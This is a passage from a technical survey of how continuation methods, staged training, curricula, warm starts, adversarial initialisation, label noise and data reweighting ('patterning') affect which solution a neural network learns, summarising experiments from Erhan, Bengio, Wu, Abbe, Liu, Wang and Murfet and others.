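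$$\frac{\Delta^2}{K^2 + \Delta^2}$$

whose only minimum is at $\Delta = 0$. With $K = 1$ and $T = 20$, this remains true if one includes the start, so descent now finds the correct speed from anywhere. The minimum also stays at $\Delta = 0$ as $K$ shrinks, whereas the smoothed double well had its minimum in the wrong place until the smoothing was gone. This requires clean data and a model that can fit them exactly. With noisy data, the pull can shift the minimum.

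Ko and co-authors matched or improved on the training loss of other methods that leave the model's architecture unchanged, often in fewer than half as many epochs. Their models also extrapolated better beyond the training period.

Researchers have also tried continuation on physics-informed networks, which represent the solution of a known equation and are trained with a loss that measures how badly the output violates the equation and its boundary conditions. In *Characterizing possible failure modes in physics-informed neural networks* (2021), Krishnapriyan and co-authors found that ordinary training failed on an equation for a quantity carried along by a fast flow. Starting with a slow flow and gradually raising its speed reduced the error by up to one or two orders of magnitude. *Learn Singularly Perturbed Solutions via Homotopy Dynamics* (2025), by Chen, Yang, Xiang and Hao, applies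 the same idea to equations in which a very small coefficient makes the solution change abruptly. They begin with a larger coefficient and lower it during training, and report faster convergence and better accuracy.

In each of these problems, knowledge of the task provides an easy version. The physical parameter or the measured trajectory gives a path along which the solution changes gradually. An image classifier has no comparable parameter, so researchers use general methods such as noise or linear activations.

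Success here still mostly means lowering the loss. In the circle example, every wrong minimum has a higher loss than the correct one, and many equations have only one solution once the boundary conditions are fixed. Equations with several solutions would test whether continuation can select among them. For example, a compressed beam can buckle to the left or to the right, and both shapes satisfy the equation exactly. By the pitchfork argument, a small sideways load early in training should decide which shape the network learns, even if training later removes the load.

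### Better optimisation or a chosen solution

The evidence for continuation is strongest where ordinary training fails outright, as with the long trajectories and, less certainly, the small digit classifier and Pentomino. The evidence is weak for standard image networks, because explicitly smoothing ResNet18 gave no gain and the successful schedules resemble what practitioners already do for other reasons. The largest models in these trials are image classifiers, so the results also provide little evidence about large language models.

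The trials use too few runs to measure selection. Sato and Iiduka's three runs per setting are enough to show a large, consistent difference in loss. But if half of ordinary runs reach a certain solution, three treated runs would all reach it one time in eight even if the treatment had no effect. The results are also uncertain because a sequence of easier problems or a schedule with small batches can give the treated network more updates than the baseline.

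None of these image and language trials specified a wanted solution beforehand and compared runs at equal training loss. When a method starts from a convex problem, all seeds begin by solving the same problem, but they may still diverge later. Hidden units are interchangeable, and when a symmetric solution splits, small random differences determine which branch each run follows. It is an open question whether the runs then differ only in the order of their units or also in their behaviour. The question-formation task of Zhao and colleagues would be a good test, because its runs split between two rules that fit the training data equally well. Training 80 seeds with an activation homotopy and 80 without, to the same loss, would show whether the homotopy changes the share that learn the English rule.

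## Trials of staged training

Staged training changes the loss in one or a few large steps, rather than the many small steps of a continuation method. The network trains on one task or dataset, then continues on another from the parameters it has reached. The first stage affects the result only by setting the starting parameters for the second.

### A first stage as a choice of basin

Suppose a first stage minimises $(x-2)^2$, whose minimum is at $x = 2$, and the second stage minimises the tilted double well of the first section. If a continuation method blends the two losses gradually, the minimum moves smoothly from 2 to 0.960, and a run that follows it ends at 0.960 with a learning rate of either 0.01 or 0.1. A staged run switches losses all at once, so it starts the double well from $x = 2$ and, as in the first section, settles at 0.960 with the smaller learning rate but at −1.036 with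 the larger. The staged run doesn't follow a minimum from one loss to the other, so the implicit function theorem doesn't apply. Its result depends on which basin of the second loss contains the end point of the first stage.

A first stage can also determine which solution training reaches when no ridge separates the solutions. In the two-weight model of the photographs, if the first stage uses an animal on a blank background, with $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 0$ and the label 1, descent from (0, 0) goes to (1, 0). The second stage uses ordinary photographs with $x_1 = x_2 = 1$ and the same label. The loss there is already zero, so the weights stay at (1, 0), whereas a run without the first stage ends at (0.5, 0.5). Both networks fit the second-stage data exactly, but only the staged network's prediction doesn't depend on the background. Reversing the stages doesn't work, because the run goes to (0.5,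 0.5) and then to (1, 0.5), which predicts 1.5 for the ordinary photographs it fit earlier.

Reordering a fixed dataset is a weaker intervention. In linear regression, training that starts from zero weights keeps the weights in the span of the inputs, so if the last stage includes every earlier example, training ends at the same smallest-norm fit whatever the order. Under the same condition, order also makes no difference to the diagonal network under gradient flow, because its solution too depends only on a weighted sum of the input vectors. In these two models, an early stage can change the final exact fit only by supplying inputs outside the span of the final data, as the blank background did. More complicated networks need not behave this way, and in some of the trials below they do not.

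### Unsupervised pretraining

*Why Does Unsupervised Pre-training Help Deep Learning?* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2010) is the most thorough study of how a first stage of training selects the basin. It examines pretraining one layer at a time, without labels. In one version, the first layer receives images with some pixels set to zero and learns to reconstruct the originals. The second layer then does the same with the first layer's output, and so on up the network. After all the layers are pretrained, the whole network trains on labelled examples.

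The experiments used networks with one to five hidden layers, trained on MNIST digits from up to 400 random starts per setting. With pretraining, the average test error fell steadily as the number of hidden layers increased from one to four. Without pretraining, the error rose when networks had more than two hidden layers, bad runs became much more common, and the five-layer networks could not be trained.

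To see whether the two groups had learned different functions, Erhan and colleagues joined each network's outputs on all the test images into one long vector, which doesn't depend on how the hidden units are numbered. They computed these vectors throughout training for 50 networks of each kind, then projected them onto a plane by two methods. The groups started in different regions and stayed there. Within each group, the runs moved together for about seven epochs, then separated and never came close again. The pretrained networks occupied a much smaller region and grew more alike during training, while the others grew less alike. A flat projection can exaggerate the gap between groups, so these pictures suggest but don't prove that the groups learned different functions.

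The stronger evidence is that, at the same training loss, pretrained networks consistently had a lower test loss than networks without pretraining. Erhan and colleagues showed this by plotting test loss against training loss after each epoch, for 400 runs of each kind. With a single hidden layer, the pretrained networks also reached a lower training loss, but with more layers they often did not. So the first stage led to different solutions, and better optimisation alone can't explain the difference in test loss. But Erhan and colleagues did not specify in advance which function the networks should learn, beyond one that generalises well.

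### A better start or a regulariser

Pretraining makes the weights larger, and its whole benefit could have come from a better scale for the starting weights. To test this, Erhan and colleagues recorded the distribution of the pretrained weights in each layer and drew new random weights independently from it. The new weights were similar in size to the pretrained ones but had none of the learned relationships between weights.

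| Start | Test error, 1 hidden layer | Test error, 2 hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary random weights | 1.81% | 1.77% |
| Random weights with pretrained sizes | 1.94% | 1.69% |
| Pretrained weights | 1.41% | 1.37% |

The standard deviations across runs were about 0.1 points, so the right sizes account for little or none of the gain.

Erhan and colleagues describe pretraining as an unusual regulariser, which is a constraint that improves generalisation at some cost in training fit. Let $R_k$ be the basins of the labelled loss, $v_k$ the volume of each basin, and $\pi_k$ the probability that pretraining ends in it. Pretraining then acts like a prior over parameters,

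$$P(\theta) = \sum_k \mathbf{1}[\theta \in R_k]\,\frac{\pi_k}{v_k}$$

which is constant inside each basin. Suppose there are two basins of equal volume and pretraining lands in the first 95 percent of the time. The second basin then carries an extra penalty of $\log(0.95/0.05) \approx 2.9$, but the penalty has no slope anywhere inside a basin. It can influence only where the labelled stage starts. A quadratic penalty, by contrast, keeps pulling on the weights throughout training.

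Several results fit this account. Pretraining helped networks with large layers and hurt those with small ones, as expected if it constrains a network that already has little capacity. Ordinary penalties on the weights gave much smaller gains. In an earlier experiment, pretraining had lowered the training error of networks with only 20 units in the top layer, which supported the optimisation account, but that experiment used early stopping. When Erhan and colleagues trained such networks without early stopping, the pretrained ones had a higher training error but still generalised better.

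The account fits less well when data is unlimited. In a second set of experiments, the networks trained on 10 million distorted digits. The benefit of an ordinary regulariser shrinks as data accumulates, but the advantage of pretraining did not. The pretrained network also reached a lower loss on the training examples, so this result does not concern a choice among solutions of equal loss. The experiments used only one seed per setting.

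### The influence of early examples

If the first part of training determines the basin, early examples should influence the final network more than later ones. Erhan and colleagues tested this by dividing the 10 million digits into ten consecutive blocks. They replaced one block with new digits, kept the other nine fixed, and trained the network to the end. They repeated this ten times for each block and measured how much the final network's outputs on a fixed test set varied.

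Replacing the earliest block of examples changed the outputs more than replacing a block in the middle. The last block also had a large influence, because the learning rate was constant and the effects of the most recent gradients had not had time to fade. Pretraining reduced the variation, even the variation caused by changing the first labelled examples. The networks in this test had one hidden layer, and the digits in every block came from the same distribution. The result therefore shows that the random choice of early examples affects the outputs, in line with the later branching experiments, but it doesn't show that an experimenter can use early examples to obtain a particular function.

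### Why layer-wise pretraining disappeared

Pascanu and colleagues credit better random starts and optimisers with replacing layer-wise pretraining. The random start that Erhan and colleagues used as their baseline suggests how much room there was for improvement. They drew each weight uniformly between $-1/\sqrt{k}$ and $1/\sqrt{k}$, where $k$ is the number of inputs to the unit, so the variance of a weight was $1/(3k)$. The slope of a sigmoid unit is at most 1/4. With layers of equal width, the typical gradient therefore shrinks on its way back through each layer by a factor of at least

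$$\frac{1}{\tfrac14\sqrt{k \cdot \tfrac{1}{3k}}} = 4\sqrt{3} \approx 6.9$$

In a network with five hidden layers, the gradient at the first layer is then about 2,300 times smaller than at the fifth. Suitably scaled random weights and units with steeper slopes avoid this without pretraining.

That explains why deep networks no longer need pretraining to learn at all. Ordinary training may still reach different solutions from those reached with pretraining, since pretraining also changed the test error of networks with one or two layers, which trained well without it. Fine-tuning of language models still uses the broader idea of starting from a network trained on another task.

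### Curricula as continuation

A curriculum keeps the task and changes which examples the network sees first. Bengio, Louradour and colleagues (2009), in *Curriculum Learning*, argue that this is a form of continuation. Let $P(z)$ be the distribution of training examples and give each example a weight $W_\lambda(z)$ between 0 and 1. At stage $\lambda$ the network trains on

$$Q_\lambda(z) \propto W_\lambda(z)\,P(z)$$

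and $\lambda$ rises from 0 to 1, where every weight is 1. They call the sequence a curriculum if no example's weight ever falls and the entropy of $Q_\lambda$, a measure of its diversity, keeps rising. Each $Q_\lambda$ defines its own average loss, so the sequence of distributions is also a sequence of losses that ends at the target.

The analogy is loose. The definition does not require the early examples to be easy, so a growing set of examples qualifies even if it is chosen at random or starts with the hardest. The definition also does not ensure that the first loss is convex or smooth. In practice, the steps can be large, since one of Bengio and colleagues' main experiments used only two stages.

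That experiment used small images of shapes. The easy set contained squares, circles and equilateral triangles, and the target set contained rectangles, ellipses and triangles of all proportions. A network with three hidden layers trained on the easy set for between 0 and 128 epochs, then on the target set until epoch 256 or until early stopping. Over 20 seeds per setting, the test error was lowest with the longest easy stage. Training on both sets together from the start did only about as well as an easy stage of 16 epochs, so the extra images do not explain the whole gain. Bengio and colleagues take this as evidence that the curriculum led to different minima, but they did not compare these runs at equal training loss, so the easy stage may also have helped the network fit the target set.

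More direct evidence that a curriculum can widen a basin comes from a very small network. *Tilting the Odds at the Lottery* (2024) varied the initial angles of a two-layer network's weights and used training data in which one example in ten was easy. Training on the easy examples first reached the optimal configuration from a considerably wider range of angles than training in random order. The advantage was largest at intermediate difficulty and vanished when the task became too hard.

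Theory gives some reason to expect modest effects elsewhere. *On the Power of Curriculum Learning in Training Deep Networks* (Hacohen and Weinshall, 2019) shows that an ideal curriculum changes the shape of the loss but, under mild conditions, not its global minimum. Such a curriculum may still make that minimum easier to reach. *An Analytical Theory of Curriculum Learning in Teacher-Student Networks* (2021) reports that in experiments across many domains, curricula have usually brought modest improvements in speed and generalisation.

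### A large comparison of orderings

In *When Do Curricula Work?*, Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2020) trained more than 25,000 image classifiers to find out when the order of examples matters. They scored how easy each image was by how reliably networks classified it when trained without it. A pacing function determined how many images were available at each point in training. They tried 180 pacing functions, each with three orders: easy first, hard first and random. The random order separates the effect of ordering from the effect of starting with a small dataset.

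On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with 100 epochs of training, no order was significantly better than ordinary training, and random order did as well as easy first. Even if none of 180 settings has any effect, the best of them will score about 2.7 standard errors above the average by luck. To account for this, Wu and colleagues trained 540 ordinary networks, divided them into 180 groups of three, and compared the best curriculum with the best group. Many pacing functions beat the average ordinary run, but none clearly beat the best group.

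Training on easy examples first did beat ordinary training in two situations. One was when training was cut to five epochs or one, and the gain was larger with one. With one epoch, a training set that grew in random order also helped. The other was training on wrong labels. When the labels of 20 to 80 percent of the CIFAR-100 images were shuffled, easy first did much better. But mislabelled images score as hard, and at noise levels of 20 and 60 percent the best pacing functions left all of them out for the whole of training. That gain came from leaving out bad data, so it isn't evidence that order matters. Experiments on larger photographs of food gave the same overall pattern.

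The gain on short budgets reflects faster learning, since it was gone by 50 epochs. The result for long training is harder to interpret as evidence about solutions. Hard-first training changed the order in which networks learned the images without improving or harming their best accuracy. Equal accuracy doesn't establish that the networks reached the same solution, since McCoy and colleagues' 100 language networks had nearly equal scores but followed different rules. Wu and colleagues ran no stress tests, so the training order may have changed how their networks behaved on unusual inputs.

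### How a curriculum makes parity learnable

Easy examples provably help a network learn the parity task. Each input is a list of $d$ numbers, each either 1 or −1, and the label is the product of $k$ of them, which the network has to identify. With $d = 100$ and $k = 5$, there are about 75 million possible choices.

If each input is 1 or −1 with equal probability, the label is uncorrelated with any single input. For example, if the label is $x_1x_2x_3$, multiplying it by $x_1$ leaves $x_2x_3$, which averages to zero. Even knowing two of the three relevant inputs doesn't help predict the label. The gradient therefore gives almost no indication of which inputs matter.

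Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi (2023), in *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs*, add a small share $\rho$ of sparse examples, in which most numbers are 1. Suppose only one number in a sparse example is −1. If it is a relevant one, the label is −1, and otherwise the label is 1. So the example reveals whether that input matters. In general, if each number has an average of $\mu$, its covariance with the label is

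$$\mu^{k-1} - \mu^{k+1} \ \text{ for a relevant input}, \qquad \mu^{k+1} - \mu^{k+1} = 0 \ \text{ for an irrelevant one}$$

With $\mu = 0.98$ and $k = 5$, the first of these is 0.037, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.43.

The training procedure in their main proof uses this signal in two stages:

1. All first-layer weights start at zero, and the network trains only these weights, using only sparse examples. The loss subtracts the average label, so each weight at first moves in proportion to the covariance above.
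2. The weights from relevant inputs grow to a fixed limit, while the others stay close to zero.
3. The first layer is now frozen, and the second layer trains on the whole dataset. Every hidden unit depends only on the sum $s$ of the relevant inputs, and the units differ in their biases.
4. The label depends only on how many relevant inputs are −1, so it is a function of $s$. The second layer has to fit $k+1$ values, which is a convex problem.

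For $k = 2$, the sum is 2, 0 or −2 and the label is 1, −1 or 1. Three hidden units are enough:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(s+3) - 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s+1) + 8\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s-1)$$

This two-stage procedure needs a number of steps roughly proportional to $d$. For training on the shuffled mixture, Abbe and colleagues prove an upper limit on accuracy after $T$ steps:

$$\frac12 + \frac{TPA}{\tau}\left(\binom{d}{k}^{-1} + C_k\,\rho^2\mu^{4k} + \frac1B\right)^{1/2}$$

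Here $P$ is the size of the network, $A$ a cap on each gradient, $\tau$ the amount of noise added to it, $B$ the batch size and $C_k$ a constant. The first term in the brackets is small because there are many possible parities, and the second because sparse examples are rare. If $\rho$ is below about $1/d^4$ and $k$ is at least 6, a network of size proportional to $d$ needs at least on the order of $d^2$ steps. With the same data and a budget proportional to $d$, the network therefore learns the function if the sparse examples come first and otherwise does little better than guessing.

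The limit applies to gradient descent with added noise. Nobody has a technique for proving such a limit for plain SGD, though Abbe and colleagues don't expect SGD to do better on ordinary networks. The theorem concerns the number of steps, so by itself it only describes a faster way to reach one function.

In experiments with fixed training sets, they trained a network with four hidden layers on parities of 100 inputs, with all layers learning at once and ten seeds per setting. They trained with and without the curriculum until the training loss was below 0.01. For some dataset sizes, only the curriculum runs were nearly perfect on new examples. The other runs also fitted the training set but had learned something other than the parity. Both kinds of run ended on the same dataset, so here, unlike in the two linear models, order alone changed which solution training reached at about equal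 training loss.

The method depends on easy examples that reveal the structure of the target. When half the examples were sparse, the curriculum slowed training. For the target $x_1x_2x_3x_4x_5 + \tfrac12 x_6\cdots x_{11}$, it helped only with the first product. For $\tfrac12(x_1x_2 + x_1\cdots x_6)$, it hardly helped.

### Data order in language models

Bengio and colleagues also tried a curriculum on language. Their network scored candidates for the last word of a five-word window from Wikipedia. The first pass of training used only windows made up of the 5,000 most frequent words, and each later pass added 5,000 words to the vocabulary, up to 20,000. The average logarithm of the correct word's rank was 2.78 with the curriculum and 2.83 without it, which correspond to typical ranks of about 16 and 17. The difference was statistically significant, but it is a small gain in the quantity being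 optimised and gives no sign of a different kind of solution.

Larger language models see much of their text only once or a few times, so their training is more like Wu and colleagues' one-epoch runs than their 100-epoch runs. Easy-first ordering could therefore save compute in pretraining. Wu and colleagues designed the short and noisy trials with this comparison in mind, though they warn against generalising to very different tasks. They also count the language models T5 (2019) and GPT-3 (2020) as examples of curricula in standard use, because their developers sampled some sources more often than others. A fixed mixture like this is not evidence about order, because it changes how often the network sees a source rather than when.

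### Warm starts

A first stage of training can make the final network worse. In 2020 Jordan Ash and Ryan Adams trained an image classifier on half of CIFAR-10, then continued training it on the whole dataset. This is called a warm start, and it is the natural approach when new data arrives. The warm-started network fitted the full training set about as well as a network trained on the whole dataset from random weights, but was less accurate on new images.

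Linear regression and the diagonal network predict no such harm, because the second dataset contains the first. The harm must come from something those models leave out. Ash and Adams pointed to an imbalance in the gradients. By the end of the first stage, the network is very confident about the old examples, so those examples contribute almost nothing to the next update and the new ones dominate it.

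Their remedy, called shrink and perturb, changes the weights once between the stages:

$$\theta \leftarrow \lambda\,\theta + \text{noise}, \qquad 0 < \lambda < 1$$

In a ReLU network with three layers and no biases, halving every weight divides the output by eight. The network still ranks the classes in the same order but is much less confident. If it classifies an old example correctly with a margin of 10 and gets a new one wrong with a margin of −10, the gradient of the logistic loss with respect to the output is about 22,000 times as large for the new example as for the old one. Halving the weights changes the margins to 1.25 and −1.25, which reduces the ratio to about 3.5. The noise adds some of the randomness of a fresh initialization.

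Shrink and perturb recovered most of the lost accuracy while keeping much of the time saved by the warm start. It is a rare example of a deliberate change between stages that affects which solution training reaches rather than how well the network fits the training data. The evidence comes from networks matched on training accuracy, which is a weaker control than matching their loss.

### Critical learning periods

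Erhan and colleagues compared the influence of early examples to critical periods in animals, when a lack of experience does lasting damage. In 2017 Alessandro Achille, Matteo Rovere and Stefano Soatto looked for the same effect in image classifiers. They trained networks on blurred photographs, then on sharp ones for a fixed period. If the blurred stage lasted too long, the networks never reached the accuracy of networks trained only on sharp photographs, even though the second stage was long enough to train a network from scratch.

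Networks largely recovered from some early disturbances, such as starting on upside-down images or shuffled labels. One plausible reason is that upside-down images, unlike blurred ones, still contain fine detail, so the early layers can learn features that remain useful.

Blurring removes detail, so training on blurred images is a natural first stage for a curriculum that moves from coarse shapes to fine ones. Such a stage can help or harm, depending on how long it lasts and what the network fails to learn during it. Lower accuracy after the blur is removed does not by itself show that training reached a different solution of equal loss, because the network may instead fit the sharp images less well.

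## Experiments that select among solutions with equal training loss

In the parity experiment of the last section, changing the order of the data changed which function a network learned, even though the training loss was about the same. Few experiments are designed to produce such a change. In the ones below, several solutions fit the training data, and the experimenters vary the starting weights, the data or the optimiser and check which solution training reaches.

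### A first stage designed to do harm

The adversarial initialisation of Liu and colleagues is a first stage of training that makes the second stage end badly. The recipe uses the training images but not their labels:

1. Make several copies of every training image, and set a random share of the pixels in each copy to zero.
2. Give every copy a random label.
3. Train the network on these copies with plain SGD, from ordinary random weights, until it gives every copy its assigned label.
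4. Discard the copies and use the resulting weights as the start for training on the original images with their true labels.

The labels follow no pattern, so the network can only memorise them. Nearly identical copies of one image usually have different labels, which forces the network to learn very complicated boundaries between classes.

For ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, this start caused the 29-point drop in test accuracy reported in the first section. Training took about the same number of epochs to fit the images from either start, so slow learning does not explain the gap. Liu and colleagues found the same pattern with four architectures on four datasets, and the largest drop was about 40 points, on CIFAR-100. Making more copies of each image lowered test accuracy further, but by less as the number of copies grew.

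The second stage barely moved the weights. Liu and colleagues measured the distance from a start $W_1$ to a final network $W_2$ as

$$d(W_1, W_2) = \frac{\|W_1 - W_2\|}{\|W_2\|}$$

For ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, this distance was 0.95 from a random start to the network trained on true labels, and 0.87 from a random start to the network that memorised random labels. It was only 0.21 from the memorising network to its retrained version, so plain SGD had stopped at a perfect fit close to its bad starting point.

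A two-dimensional example illustrates such a fit, using two well-separated clusters of 50 points each. From a random start, a small network learned a simple boundary about as far from both clusters as possible. After memorising random labels, it learned a needlessly convoluted boundary that passed close to many points but still classified them all correctly.

### How ordinary training removes the harm

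Practitioners usually add momentum, an L2 penalty (the quadratic penalty on the weights) and data augmentation to plain SGD. Liu and colleagues trained ResNet18 with every combination of the three, five times each, using random crops and mirror images of the training pictures as the augmentation.

| Added to plain SGD | Test accuracy, random start | Test accuracy, adversarial start |
|---|---|---|
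| Nothing | 84.8% | 56.0% |
| L2 penalty | 87.4% | 83.2% |
| Augmentation | 93.4% | 89.4% |
| Momentum | 89.2% | 89.0% |
| Augmentation and L2 penalty | 94.7% | 94.2% |
| Augmentation and momentum | 93.4% | 92.8% |
| L2 penalty and momentum | 89.1% | 88.9% |
| All three | 95.3% | 95.3% |

Training accuracy was at least 99.99 percent in every row. Any one addition removed most of the harm, and all three together removed it completely.

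Augmentation and the penalty work partly by giving the two solutions different losses. A network that has memorised particular images may misclassify their mirror images and so fail to fit the augmented data. The penalty raises the loss more for a network with large weights than for one with small weights. Liu and colleagues argue that regularisation also steers training when it is still far from any minimum, by raising the loss of complicated networks even when they fit the data badly. They leave the exact mechanism open.

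Momentum needs a different explanation because it doesn't change the loss. With the usual coefficient of 0.9, a steady gradient eventually moves the weights ten times as far per step as it would without momentum. Liu and colleagues used the same learning rates with and without momentum, so their momentum runs had a much larger effective step size. They note that a very large learning rate might let plain SGD escape a bad start. The momentum result may therefore be a learning-rate effect. Running plain SGD with larger steps could test this.

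The distances are weaker evidence of an escape than they appear. With all three additions, the distance from the adversarial start to the final network was 12.4, about 60 times the distance under plain SGD. But the formula divides by the length of the final weight vector, so by the triangle inequality the starting weights must have been at least 11.4 times as long as the final ones. Much of the movement was therefore shrinkage, which has little effect on the output of a network that normalises its layers.

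Equal test accuracy also doesn't establish that the two starting points led to the same function. Even with augmentation and the penalty, a small accuracy gap of 0.5 points remained between them. If the reported spreads are standard deviations, that gap is nearly six standard errors.

The starting point can determine which perfect fit training reaches, but ordinary regularisation can undo this effect. A useful property given to a network through its starting point would also have to survive the rest of training. It might survive more easily than memorised random labels, since regularisation need not work against it, but this experiment tested only a harmful starting point.

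### Escape through label noise

Damian and colleagues used the same kind of starting point to test their theorem that label noise moves training towards flatter minima. They trained a ResNet18 on random labels and then on the true CIFAR-10 labels, which left it with perfect training accuracy and 48 percent test accuracy. Ordinary SGD would stay there, because its updates vanish at zero loss. They continued training with label noise, changing each label with probability 0.2 each time the network used it. They used no data augmentation or weight decay.

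Over three seeds, the median test accuracy rose to within 1 point of an ordinary SGD run from a random start. Test accuracy recovered completely from 76 percent when training began at a second point, which full-batch gradient descent had reached. In both cases the trace of the Hessian fell as test accuracy rose, as expected from the theorem. Larger learning rates had a stronger effect.

The experiment clearly shows that label noise can move a network between solutions that fit the clean training data. It is less clear that the slow drift in the theorem caused the whole change. With two classes and logistic loss, flipping a fifth of the labels lowers the best margin for each example from infinity to $\log 4 \approx 1.39$. At a margin of 10, the average gradient with respect to the margin is then about 0.2 in magnitude, compared with 0.00005 without flipping. A confident network therefore starts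 well away from the minimum of the noisy loss, and a large gradient moves it toward that minimum before any drift along the minima begins. This initial movement could by itself disrupt what the network had memorised. Starting at the minimum of the noisy loss would separate the two effects.

### Patterning

Adversarial initialisation and label noise affect how well a network generalises. Wang and Murfet tried to control which of two specific algorithms a network learns by changing the training data. Their method, patterning, starts from a desired change in the network's internal structure and calculates how to reweight the training examples to produce it.

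The calculation uses the Bayesian posterior over the parameters. An observable $\phi(w)$ is a number one can compute from the parameters $w$, for example how much the loss rises when one attention head changes. Giving a little more weight to a training example $x$ changes the posterior, and so changes the average of $\phi$. The susceptibility measures the rate of this change:

$$\chi_x = -\mathrm{Cov}\bigl[\phi(w),\ \ell_x(w) - L(w)\bigr]$$

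Here $\ell_x$ is the loss on example $x$, $L$ is the average loss, and the covariance is over parameters drawn from the posterior. The minus sign appears because extra weight on $x$ makes parameters with high loss on $x$ less probable. If $\phi$ tends to be high at those parameters, its average falls.

To estimate susceptibilities, Wang and Murfet start from a trained network and take many small, noisy gradient steps, with a penalty that keeps the parameters near their starting values. At each point they record the observable and the loss on each example.

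The susceptibilities form a matrix $\chi$ with one row per observable and one column per example. For small changes $dh$ in the weights of the examples, the averages of the observables change by $d\mu = \chi\,dh$. Patterning inverts this relation:

$$dh = \chi^{\dagger}\,d\mu$$

where $\chi^{\dagger}$ is the pseudoinverse of $\chi$. If the desired change is achievable, this gives the smallest change in the data that produces it.

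For instance, suppose there are two observables and three examples, and

$$\chi = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 3 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The formula gives $dh = (-1/3,\ 1/3,\ 0)$ for lowering the average of the top observable by 1 and raising that of the bottom one by 1. The third example affects both observables equally, so its weight stays the same. When the two rows have equal length, as they do here, each example's change in weight is proportional to the difference between its two susceptibilities.

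### Counting or nesting

Wang and Murfet tested patterning on Li and colleagues' parentheses task, in which a counting rule and a nesting rule both fit the training data. Half of the 200,000 training strings were properly nested. The other half had unequal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, so both rules reject them. Strings with equal numbers but improper nesting appeared only in the test, where a network that follows the nesting rule scores close to 1 and one that counts scores close to 0.

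The observables measured how much the loss rises around each solution, a quantity closely related to the local learning coefficient. When losses are equal, the posterior gives more weight to the solution with the lower coefficient, so the plan was to add examples that would raise the unwanted solution's coefficient relative to the other's.

Wang and Murfet computed susceptibilities for 1,024 training strings on 30 networks that Li and colleagues had already trained. They then compared the three networks with the highest test accuracy to the three with the lowest. The susceptibilities of two kinds of string differed greatly between these groups. "Almost nested" strings are properly nested except for two extra closing parentheses at the end, as in "(())))". "Almost equal" strings have two more parentheses of one kind than the other, and their running total of openings minus closings is mostly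 negative, as in "))()". Wang and Murfet then wrote simple procedures to generate more strings of each kind.

Both rules reject all of these strings, so the new examples contain no direct information about which rule is wanted. This makes the task a much better test of selection than one where the added data rules out a solution. In the photograph model, the added data did rule one out, because the background-only network was wrong on a picture of an animal on a blank background.

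They trained 100 new networks on each dataset, from ten seeds and ten data orders:

| Training data | Mean test accuracy | Rules learned |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 | mostly counting, some nesting |
| More almost nested strings | 0.004 | counting in all 100 runs |
| More almost equal strings | 0.497 | a larger share of nesting |

Wang and Murfet do not give exact counts for the original data or for the data with more almost equal strings. If every run scored exactly 0 or 1, about 31 of 100 runs learned nesting on the original data and about 50 did with more almost equal strings. That difference is about 2.7 standard errors, which would rarely happen by chance if the runs were independent. But each seed and each data order appears in ten runs, so the runs are not fully independent and the evidence is somewhat weaker. The shift to counting is too large for this dependence to matter.

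This is the clearest demonstration so far of choosing between two specific solutions that both fit the data. However, the experimenters could eliminate nesting but could not reliably produce it.

### What explains the shift

The almost nested strings worked as the theory predicted. The local learning coefficient, measured on the new data, rose for networks that used nesting and hardly changed for those that counted. The almost equal strings should have raised the coefficient for networks that counted, but they lowered it for both kinds of network, and much more for those that used nesting. They still moved training in the intended direction, but by a different mechanism than planned.

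Wang and Murfet suggest that the changes to the data were too large for the relation $d\mu = \chi\,dh$, which describes infinitesimal changes. They replaced 36,600 of the 100,000 rejected strings to make one dataset and removed 67,100 to make the other.

The susceptibility also differs from the rate at which the coefficient changes, because its formula averages the old loss over the new posterior, while the coefficient on the new data depends on the new loss. For example, at a bowl-shaped minimum with one parameter, giving more weight to an example with high curvature narrows the posterior and lowers the average old loss, but the coefficient stays at 1/2. This difference could have contributed to the surprise.

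Both shifts have a simpler explanation that doesn't need a posterior. In "(())))", the running total goes 1, 2, 1, 0, −1, −2, so the nesting violation appears only near the end. In "))()", it goes −1, −2, −1, −2, so the violation appears at the first symbol. Both strings end at −2, so the error in the count is equally large. Almost nested strings may therefore favour counting because their nesting violation is hard to detect, and almost equal strings may favour nesting because theirs is easy to detect. A useful control would replace the same number of strings at random, or with hard examples that a person chose without using susceptibilities. Susceptibilities helped identify these strings, but the experiment doesn't establish that susceptibilities are necessary or that they work for the reason given.

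The prediction that data will steer ordinary training also assumes that SGD tends to reach solutions that the posterior favours. The results are consistent with this hypothesis, but the simpler explanation predicts them too. Moreover, the measurements are local. Hitchcock and colleagues, who also use susceptibilities, keep the sampler near the trained parameters $w^*$ with a prior proportional to $e^{-\gamma\|w-w^*\|^2/2}$, where a larger $\gamma$ holds it closer. Such a measurement describes the region around a solution that some run has already reached and doesn't estimate the chance that another run will reach it.

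For the same reason, patterning in this form requires examples of both solutions. Wang and Murfet had 30 trained networks and could tell which rule each followed by testing it on the strings left out of training. If every ordinary run had learned to count, they would have had no nesting network to measure. An experimenter who wants a solution that no run has found would first need another way to construct it.

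### Strengthening or suppressing a circuit

Wang and Murfet also used patterning on a language model with 3 million parameters, two layers and eight attention heads per layer. They targeted the induction circuit, a set of heads that continues repeated text. If "the cat" appeared earlier and the model reads "the" again, the circuit raises the probability of "cat". Each token in the training text had 16 susceptibilities, one per head. The second principal component of these susceptibilities separated repeated patterns like this from other text.

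They multiplied the loss on tokens at the repeated-pattern end of this direction by 0, 1, 2 or 4 and trained four models with each setting. With weight 0, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. With weights 2 and 4, they formed earlier and became stronger. Ordinary models usually had one induction head and sometimes two, while models with weight 4 often had three.

The experiment shows control over an internal mechanism, but not selection between solutions of equal loss. On the original text, the model without the circuit had the highest loss and the unmodified model the lowest. It is also unsurprising that a model doesn't learn to continue repeated text when repeated text hardly counts in training. As a side effect, the changes shifted the heads' responses to word endings, numbers and opening delimiters.

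The compute required would be an obstacle for larger models. Training the small model took the equivalent of about 15 million forward passes, while measuring the susceptibilities took about 7.7 billion, some 500 times as many. Wang and Murfet expect this ratio to fall as models get larger and suggest training a second model to predict susceptibilities. They also propose adjusting the data during training, which would keep each change small, but have not yet tested this.

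### Optimisers and forgetting

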